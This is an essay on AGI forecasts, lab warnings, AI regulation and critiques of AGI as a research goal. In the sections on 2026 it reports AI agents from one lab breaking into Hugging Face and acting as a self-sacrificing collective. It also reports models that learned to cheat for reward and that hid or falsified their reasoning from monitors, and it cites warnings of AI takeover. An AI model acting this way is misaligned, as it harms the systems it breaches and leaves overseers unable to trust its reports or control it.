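Patel and Erdil can agree about what AI has done in mathematics and still disagree about how much it reveals about other work. If skill at problems with checkable answers carries over to choosing research directions, running a business or judging an argument, Patel's date is reasonable. If each of these needs its own slow and expensive training, 2040 is easier to believe. METR's tests of judgement support Erdil's view for now, but they measure current models, not how quickly later ones will improve.

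### What respectability does to a forecast

People inside the leading companies have seen models and data that outsiders haven't, so their forecasts deserve some extra weight. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. Outsiders therefore have to trust insiders about evidence that nobody else can check.

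Those people also have money at stake. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centres will raise it more easily if investors expect AGI in three years rather than thirty. But Legg settled on his date when DeepMind was a tiny start-up, so Google's money can't be the reason for it. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which sells training material for automating work, yet his dates are later than Patel's.

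Selection probably explains more of the gap between forecasts inside and outside AGI companies than dishonesty does. Imagine 1,000 researchers whose expected dates for AGI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2090, with a median of 2060. If only the 250 who expect it before 2045 apply to work at an AGI company, the applicants' median date is about 2037. The company's staff would then expect AGI about 23 years sooner than the field as a whole, although nobody had lied or changed their mind.

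AGI's fringe status also distorted forecasts. When admitting an interest in AGI could damage a researcher's reputation, saying "never" or "not for a century" was safer than saying "in twenty years". Predicted timelines have shortened since 2022. This may be partly because researchers feel free to give dates they already believed and partly because the models' abilities surprised them, but the surveys can't separate the two effects.

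A forecast that AGI is near can also help to bring it about sooner. Someone who believes the forecast has a reason to fund AGI, join a laboratory or start a rival one, all of which bring more people and computers to the work. The conference-goers of 2009 thought that even $100 billion a year would make little difference. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend more than seven times that on capital expenditure in 2026, though much of this spending would have made sense without any belief in AGI. If AGI arrives early, forecasters who influenced the spending will appear to have predicted well, even if their date would have been wrong without it.

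Forecasts about the next year are less vulnerable to this, and they provide the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews volunteers' forecasts for 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Most of the volunteers expected human-level AI fairly soon, but this had not made them too optimistic, at least about test scores.

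The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has been too cautious on a similar question. In the spring of 2026, its experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the panel was still answering. The same experts had predicted an eight-hour horizon for 2030. But even an accurate one-year forecast of test scores cannot show whether the forecaster is right about how much the tests have to do with AGI.

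## How warnings changed as the labs took up the goal

Before 2023, researchers risked looking foolish if they predicted AGI, and even more so if they said it might kill everyone. Most of those who openly gave that warning had some protection. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the former Singularity Institute, which he had founded, and Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell held university posts. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had given the same warning by 2015, did not need anyone to hire them.

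Other researchers were more worried than their silence suggested. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in natural language processing, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though some of them may have been thinking of military uses rather than AGI. That summer, the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Respondents could say this without consequences because the survey was anonymous.

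Criticising an employer's own product was riskier. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

### Spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" is dated 22 March 2023, the day Microsoft's researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The signatories asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Musk, who was setting up xAI at the time. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no lab paused. Yudkowsky also refused to sign, because he thought six months was far too short.

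Dario Amodei still thinks the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to work out how to verify a slowdown and who would enforce it. By 2026, staff at the same companies were asking for help with this.

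On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He had worked there since 2013, when Google bought the AlexNet team's company, and he added on Twitter that it had acted very responsibly. He had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did. At 75 he was risking less than a younger researcher would have, but he was hard to dismiss as an outsider because he had helped to invent the methods he was warning about.

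On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Shane Legg. The statement required no specific action, whereas the pause letter would have stopped the three executives' most important work for six months. But an engineer at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic who wanted to say that AGI might be catastrophic could now cite their own chief executive. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, didn't sign, and told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

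### Warning as a job

The companies soon employed people to work on the risks. Anthropic published a "Responsible Scaling Policy" in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents over the next eight months. Under these policies, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a set threshold, the company has to add stronger safeguards before releasing it or, in some cases, before developing it further. This turns a vague fear into something an engineer can check. However, each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

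In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Both men resigned the following May, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

That same month, journalists discovered that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms. In June 2024 thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI staff, signed an open letter accusing AI companies of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns, according to *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Six withheld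 their names.

By then, executives could warn of extinction in general terms without penalty, and some had built careers on doing so, but an employee who said a company was being careless with a particular system could still lose a fortune.

### The argument for careful developers at the front

People who think AGI could be catastrophic need a reason to build it. Altman's email to Musk in 2015 contained the core of one, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out a fuller version. It depends on five premises:

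1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how.
3. A careful company can stay careful while it competes for customers and investors.
4. The company has to be at or near the front to influence the others.
5. Its presence removes more danger than the extra competition adds.

The events of 2022 support the first premise. Anthropic had a chatbot ready that summer and held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and the race began anyway. But the founders of these companies also helped to make the premise true. OpenAI and Anthropic each began as an answer to a rival, so three companies were soon competing where there had been one. Each founder may have been right that staying out alone would achieve little, but something might have changed if all of them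 had stayed out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is named after the standard model of this problem, in which each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had stopped together.

The second premise is plausible, since developers choose which safeguards to install and when to hold a model back, but it is less clear how much difference a careful company makes. Amodei's example of what can go wrong is from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He concedes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly.

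There is evidence on both sides of the third premise. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the company recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. But OpenAI also began as a careful alternative to a careless rival, and within nine years its head of safety research had left in protest. Anthropic went public this autumn, and its public shareholders may be less patient about delays.

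Amodei supports the fourth with a story about hiring. He says he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It would give a company influence without having the best model, and Amodei accepts that the effect still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Independent evaluators such as METR also influence the laboratories without training frontier models, though they rely on the companies for access.

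The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which is the hardest to check. Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose careless developers, left to themselves, would build AGI with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A careful company joins them, has an even chance of getting there first and would run only a 10% risk, so the overall risk falls to 15%. But if the extra competition makes everyone test less and raises every risk by half, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. In this example, the company makes things worse if competition raises every risk by more than a third. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people best placed to estimate them run the companies.

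Even if all five premises are true, they justify a company only if it is more careful than whoever would otherwise be in its place. OpenAI's founders believed they would be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's founders believed they would be more careful than OpenAI.

### Calls for limits, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The warning had become respectable well outside computer science. No head of a leading laboratory signed, although several had signed the extinction statement two years earlier.

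The labs moved closer to this position in 2026, as they grew alarmed by their own systems. On 4 June Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reports. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July.

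A week later, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier AI published "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories, and included Amodei. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, a request open to both people who thought the current pace was fine and people who wanted to stop at once.

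*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) quotes OpenAI's reply, which put the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future". That point seemed to come quickly. Six days after Greg Brockman's "AGI era" briefing, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported the company's view that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd".

Amodei published the first of his two essays on 12 September. He wanted to slow AI development because AI was now doing much of the work of building better AI, and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", even sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democracies agree on limits, and then seeking an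 understanding with governments such as China's. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

His second essay, published on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis backed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on keeping humans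 in control.

None of them asked for a halt. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first, people would lose its benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. He adds, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Some of his own staff may already disagree. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said many employees of the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be safely released. Training by reward had taught models to cheat for higher scores, and some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several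 feared executives would put profit first.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Mills's sources for the internal debates are anonymous, so readers can't tell how representative they are. The people who doubted specific models asked not to be identified, whereas in July more than a thousand employees put their names to a general request that their employers supported.

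Researchers outside the companies could be blunter. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" ("'Sock puppets'", Forbes Australia, November 2026). Much like Mills's sources, he worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people.

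### Washington and Beijing

Governments first agreed on a warning in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The mood had changed by February 2025, when JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

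President Trump went further after Amodei's September essay, calling the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In a phone call, Jensen Huang of Nvidia agreed with him that people were too alarmed.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety practices. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

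Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so one can't infer much from the force's name. The announcement, as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), says the force will keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, but doesn't mention a loss of control. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) reports that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had moved from denying the danger to setting up an office that might deal with it. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

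In China, a warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, in November 2026. "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

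A Chinese official who worries about AGI can now cite the party's own journal, but the essay doesn't set policy, and Beijing's firmest plans are still for putting AI to use. The essay also weakens one argument against slowing down, that China's leaders see no danger and would race ahead. But it doesn't show that they would accept limits or let foreigners verify compliance.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

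Many critics think warnings of extinction advertise the product, because a system powerful enough to end the world would also be able to do routine work such as accounting, which may attract investors. OpenAI's GPT-2 gave them an early example. In February 2019 the company withheld the full model for fear of misuse and got far more press coverage than a routine release would have. It published the model that November, and no evident disaster followed. Quartz wrote that one of Amodei's essays from early 2026 also read "as a positioning statement".

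Advertising can't explain the whole history of the warning, which is older than the companies. Good and Yudkowsky had no product to sell, and Hinton left a well-paid job before repeating it. If calls to slow down were good advertising, investors should also welcome them. But ABC News reported that suppliers' share prices slipped on the first trading morning after Amodei's September essay, because less building would mean less demand for chips and construction materials. This is a rough test, since the shares were those of suppliers, not the labs. A seller's motive also doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because companies can profit from fear of real dangers, as burglar-alarm companies do.

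A sharper version of the charge is that the companies want rules only they can afford. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that such requirements would not work for the many businesses adapting small models. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would barely affect a company spending billions but would put a start-up that had raised $30 million out of business.

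Trump had asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The tobacco industry came close when Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put American cigarettes under federal regulation. Its smaller rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would protect the leading brand. Anthropic is in a similar position. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and had been preparing to sell shares.

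A law could meet Sacks's objection by covering only the most expensive models. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it, although a company that mainly wanted to burden small rivals would have had no reason to. The governor vetoed the bill. Such a law would also exempt small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and safety advocates worry about those too.

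In September, Sacks offered an alternative, telling the laboratories to slow down without asking for anything in return and saying that product liability should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But a company that slows down alone may just lose customers to one that doesn't. Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law, which is presumably why Amodei says some kinds of coordination need the government's help. Liability is also a weak deterrent against an accident so large that no company could pay for it, or that leaves nobody to sue.

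Altman's record gives sceptics more grounds for doubt. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and in November 2026 he again wanted laboratories to prove their safeguards. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed. But someone unsure of his sincerity can still judge the proposals. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI don't design.

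### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Days after the pause letter came out, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that it focused on imaginary dangers and ignored real ones, such as worker exploitation, data taken without permission and power concentrated in a few companies. Legislators have limited time, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for problems such as biased hiring software. A focus on distant danger also suits the companies better, because nobody can yet sue them over it.

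The objection assumes that concern about one danger reduces concern about the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this assumption in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

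These experiments measured what members of the public felt just after reading a few headlines. Gebru and her colleagues were at least as concerned about lawmakers, journalists and funders, who have fixed hours and budgets, but there is less evidence about them. In the essay "Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI", Erich Grunewald looked at policy, fundraising and online interest after the 2023 statements and found no sign that work on present harms had suffered. Interest in AI of every kind was growing so fast that year that both causes could gain at once. His comparison would not detect a loss if one cause received a smaller share of a much larger total, and the two might compete more directly if interest stopped growing.

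Present harms have also become harder to separate from future risks. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 damaged the company, and Amodei uses it as his main evidence of what a more capable swarm might do.

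## Why the shift happened, and the case against AGI as a goal

Timnit Gebru's complaint about the pause letter was part of a broader objection, shared by a number of other critics, that AI researchers should not be aiming at AGI at all. How much the goal's popularity counts against these critics depends on why people adopted it. If companies took it up because machines had improved, the critics have to explain why the improvement doesn't matter, but its popularity is poor evidence of its merit if a few rich believers paid for its rise.

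### Five explanations

People usually give one of five reasons for the change, and each of them runs into at least one awkward case.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical results | Organisations adopt the goal soon after machines do something new | DeepMind adopted it two years before AlexNet |
| Cheap computing and abundant capital | The goal spreads when money is easy, starting with the richest companies | Apple could afford it and never adopted it |
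| A network of believers and investors | The goal spreads among people who know each other and reaches strangers late | DeepSeek, which runs on a Chinese hedge fund's profits |
| Shared ideology | People hold the goal before they have evidence and keep it when projects fail | Microsoft, which first invested mainly to catch up with Google |
| Commercial storytelling | Talk of AGI runs ahead of products and attracts money | Webmind told the story in 2001 and still failed |

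DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started out with the goal of building AGI, but the big technology companies adopted it only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. GPT-3 had appeared two and a half years earlier and was probably the bigger surprise to researchers, yet Meta and Amazon did not respond by announcing that they would build AGI. The timing therefore seems to be weaker evidence that technical results caused the shift than it first appears.

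ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, so Google's managers had a competitor to worry about. Microsoft had similarly worried about Google before it invested in OpenAI. Rivalry may account for more of the adoption of AGI as a goal after 2022 than any of the usual explanations, which leave it out.

Ideology and personal connections explain how DeepMind began better than research results do. Neural networks were still out of fashion when its founders started the company, so anyone waiting for evidence would not have invested. Goertzel credits the AGI conferences, DeepMind and ties to people such as Peter Thiel with bringing the idea of AGI to a wider public. The pattern lasted for another decade. According to Globaia, most of Anthropic's first investors were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries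 to calculate how to do the most good, or to related groups.

But the believers had known each other since the 1990s and funded very little for most of that time. Their money achieved more once there was promising work in deep learning to fund.

Computing power was clearly necessary. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and a 1970s computer that did a million a second would have needed ten billion years. Money alone had not been enough. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put about a billion dollars into the Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed by its own standards. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares the initiative to today's AGI projects because it also promised broad advances from more computing power and data.

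AGI spread as a goal while money was getting harder to raise. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, and venture investment fell. Amazon, xAI and DeepSeek took up the goal in those same months. The largest companies could pay from their own profits. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) found that growth in capital and research spending by listed American companies had come entirely from the largest firms that were positive about AI. Those firms had both cash and optimism, so the finding can't show which mattered more. Apple's case suggests that cash alone doesn't lead a company to pursue AGI.

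### What the Chinese laboratories show

The investors who backed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not build China's AI companies. By 2023, therefore, a company could adopt AGI as a goal without help from Thiel's circle.

This is an imperfect test, because the idea of AGI had already reached China. AGI researchers held their annual conference in Beijing in 2013, and Chinese and American engineers read the same papers. DeepSeek and Alibaba also announced AGI as a goal after ChatGPT's release, so they may have been following their American rivals.

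The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is a better test, because it predates ChatGPT and did not centre its work on language models. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is an academic known for his work in computer vision, and his aim resembles that of the Dartmouth founders. A few researchers in mainstream academic AI apparently still wanted to pursue general intelligence and needed only a sponsor.

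A broader ideology might explain the shift in both countries. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives talk, describes a conviction that technology is the main cause of social change and the best way to solve almost any problem. *The Compulsory Imaginary* finds something similar in essays by Altman and Amodei. Altman presents AGI as the next in a series of named ages, and Amodei presents it as a faster route to where humanity was already going. In both accounts, building it hardly seems to be a decision. These studies may describe the executives well, but technology executives had a similar faith in technology in 1995. Because that belief changed so little, it can explain who moved first but not why so many others followed in 2023.

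### Counting the talk

Evidence for the storytelling explanation is mostly indirect. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*, counted 337 companies that mentioned AI on earnings calls between mid-March and mid-June, about twice the five-year average. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI with productivity on such calls referred to future gains. Meanwhile, one measure of American productivity had grown by only 0.07% in a year.

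Executives were clearly promising more than they could yet report. But both studies searched for "AI", so they counted a bank describing its fraud detector the same as a company planning a superintelligence, and they can't show how often firms invoke AGI.

*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examined 100 highly cited machine-learning papers and found that 79% valued "generalization". That doesn't show an interest in AGI, because the term usually means doing well on data a model hasn't seen, which even a spam filter has to do. *Automating Ambiguity* also found that between 2008–09 and 2018–19, the share of these papers with corporate ties nearly doubled, to 79%, and the share with ties to big technology companies rose more than fivefold, to 58%. Big technology companies therefore had a great deal of influence over the field's direction before most of them had adopted AGI as a goal.

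Stories about AGI also need some evidence to draw on. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* treats AGI largely as a product of speculation, but accepts that the visible progress of generative AI lends the idea credibility. Webmind's investors had no comparable system to try for themselves.

The explanations apply to successive stages. Belief and personal connections got a few laboratories started before ordinary investors would have funded them. Those laboratories then used Google's and Microsoft's money to produce results that frightened their competitors into following. Without people who wanted AGI, general models would probably have arrived later, because those people spent millions of dollars on predicting text before they had customers for it. The models might still have come without them, since Google researchers invented the transformer to translate text.

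If Meta and Amazon adopted AGI as a goal because a rival had, their decisions are not independent judgements that it is worth building, so the goal's popularity is weaker evidence in its favour.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made one of the fullest cases against AGI as the field's guiding goal in a 2025 conference paper. They describe six traps that AI research would face anyway and argue that talk of AGI makes them worse.

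The *illusion of consensus* arises when people who share a word assume they share a goal. After Jensen Huang said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, noted that no one could agree on what that meant. Someone who saw only Huang's remark could have assumed that researchers had agreed on a definition of AGI and that a machine had met it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't want to end such disagreements. People also argue about what privacy and fairness mean, and those arguments reveal conflicts between their values.

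Pursuing AGI is also *supercharging bad science*, in their view, because a vague aim permits weak experiments. One team took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". Researchers can also present a lucky discovery as something they had predicted. If a model has a 5% chance of passing each of 20 unrelated tests by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one that way. A team that promised only "progress towards general intelligence" can then present whichever test the model passed as the one that mattered, which it couldn't do if it had named the test beforehand.

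*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. Their examples include Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence, which looks like neutral mathematics but gives simple puzzles far more weight than skilled work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by three of the same people, describes whether intelligence belongs to individuals as another such choice. A hospital team can treat a patient whom none of its members could treat alone, so a standard based on one educated adult leaves out much of what people can do. But any measure requires such a choice, and Legg and Hutter at least stated theirs openly.

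In a *goal lottery*, luck or incentives determine a field's aims. Deep learning benefited from luck, because chips good at parallel processing happened to suit it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distrust the race for top scores on popular tests, including François Chollet's ARC puzzles, because press attention gives companies an incentive to chase the scores. The confusion over GPT-6 Astra's two results supports their concern.

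*Generality debt* takes its name from technical debt, the shortcuts in a program that someone will have to fix later. A developer who says a system can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. Globaia cites Galactica, a Meta language model, as an example from Gebru's work with the philosopher Émile Torres. Meta advertised it as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Engineers test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but Meta had set no comparable limits on Galactica's use.

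*Normalised exclusion* means leaving the people a system will affect, and experts from other fields, out of decisions about its goals. Pursuing AGI makes this worse because only a few companies can afford the computers it requires. Globaia cites the chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, who said investors had withdrawn because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. But the large models were poor at those languages.

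### What could replace AGI

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers make their goals specific, pursue many goals by different methods, and let more people help choose them. For example, a translation project could name the language, the kind of text and the acceptable error rate, and speakers of the language could help set all three. Funders would also spread computing power more evenly across different approaches.

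They consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition, and credit Morris and colleagues with a serious attempt at one. But they think people often want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word now carries so much hope and fear that careful researchers can't prevent others from exploiting it. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

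This aim is even vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI already says it is building AGI to benefit all of humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. That is true for a program that reads X-rays, but it is much harder to check whether a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has been good for them overall.

A specific goal can still be a bad one. The $100 billion profit threshold in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was specific but measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's target of an automated research intern by September 2026 was much clearer than AGI, but one company chose it for its own purposes, so it satisfies only the first of the three recommendations.

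The best argument for a general goal is what its supporters have produced. Someone listing useful projects in 2015 would probably have put translation, programming and mathematics under separate headings, and would not have proposed predicting text as a way to make progress on all three. But a field with many goals would still have room for people to try this. The recommendations are a much stronger case against giving AGI most of the computers and attention than against anyone pursuing it. Gebru and Torres go further and want researchers to return to systems with a defined scope that engineers can test, which would exclude AGI.

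### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres also ask why anyone wanted AGI. Their 2024 article "The TESCREAL Bundle" traces the desire to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first three had followers on the mailing lists of the 1990s. Cosmists, in Goertzel's version, hope that humanity's successors will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's blog LessWrong, try to improve human reasoning. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

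The historical argument starts with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock through breeding. American states later sterilised people by force, and California continued until 1979. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, used the name "transhumanism" for the hope that humanity could transcend itself. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that genetic engineering, and later the prospect of nanotechnology and AI, suggested that people could redesign themselves without waiting generations for selective breeding. Transhumanists took up these methods, and some later founded or funded the companies building AGI.

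*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, concludes that eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It adds that developers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the argument to AI safety researchers, claiming that the humanity they hope to save does not really include Black and other marginalised people.

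Parts of this argument are well supported. The same few investors appear repeatedly in the early history of AGI companies, and Globaia cites messages from 1996 in which leading members of the Extropian list ranked races by intelligence. Gebru, who saw AGI's change of status from inside the field, told Truthdig that many researchers laughed when Elon Musk was comparing AI to a demon, and that she could avoid people who thought that way. By 2023 she found them behind so much of the funding that she could no longer avoid them.

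But an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true or worth pursuing. Galton also developed the statistics of correlation, which doctors use to protect people he would have called unfit. Before Huxley's essay, Alan Turing had written about general machine intelligence and the Dartmouth founders had proposed to work on it, so the goal has more than one origin. Gebru and Torres can reply that their charge is about attitudes that persist today. That charge would be serious whatever the history, but it needs evidence about how present-day laboratories make decisions and whom their systems harm, which the history of the idea can't provide.

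The bundle may also be too loose to explain much. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that it includes both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay costs lives. Brennan accepts that they share assumptions, such as that the future will soon become very strange, but compares this to American Republicans and Democrats both assuming that voters should choose their leaders. A person can also accept one of the seven ideas without the rest. For example, an effective altruist may fear AI but not want to live forever or settle other planets.

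Torres answers that the optimists and the doomsayers want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Brennan thinks this difference is what matters. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years, whatever they believe about future generations. If so, the way to settle the dispute is to study AI.

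### Conspiracy theory and deep hype

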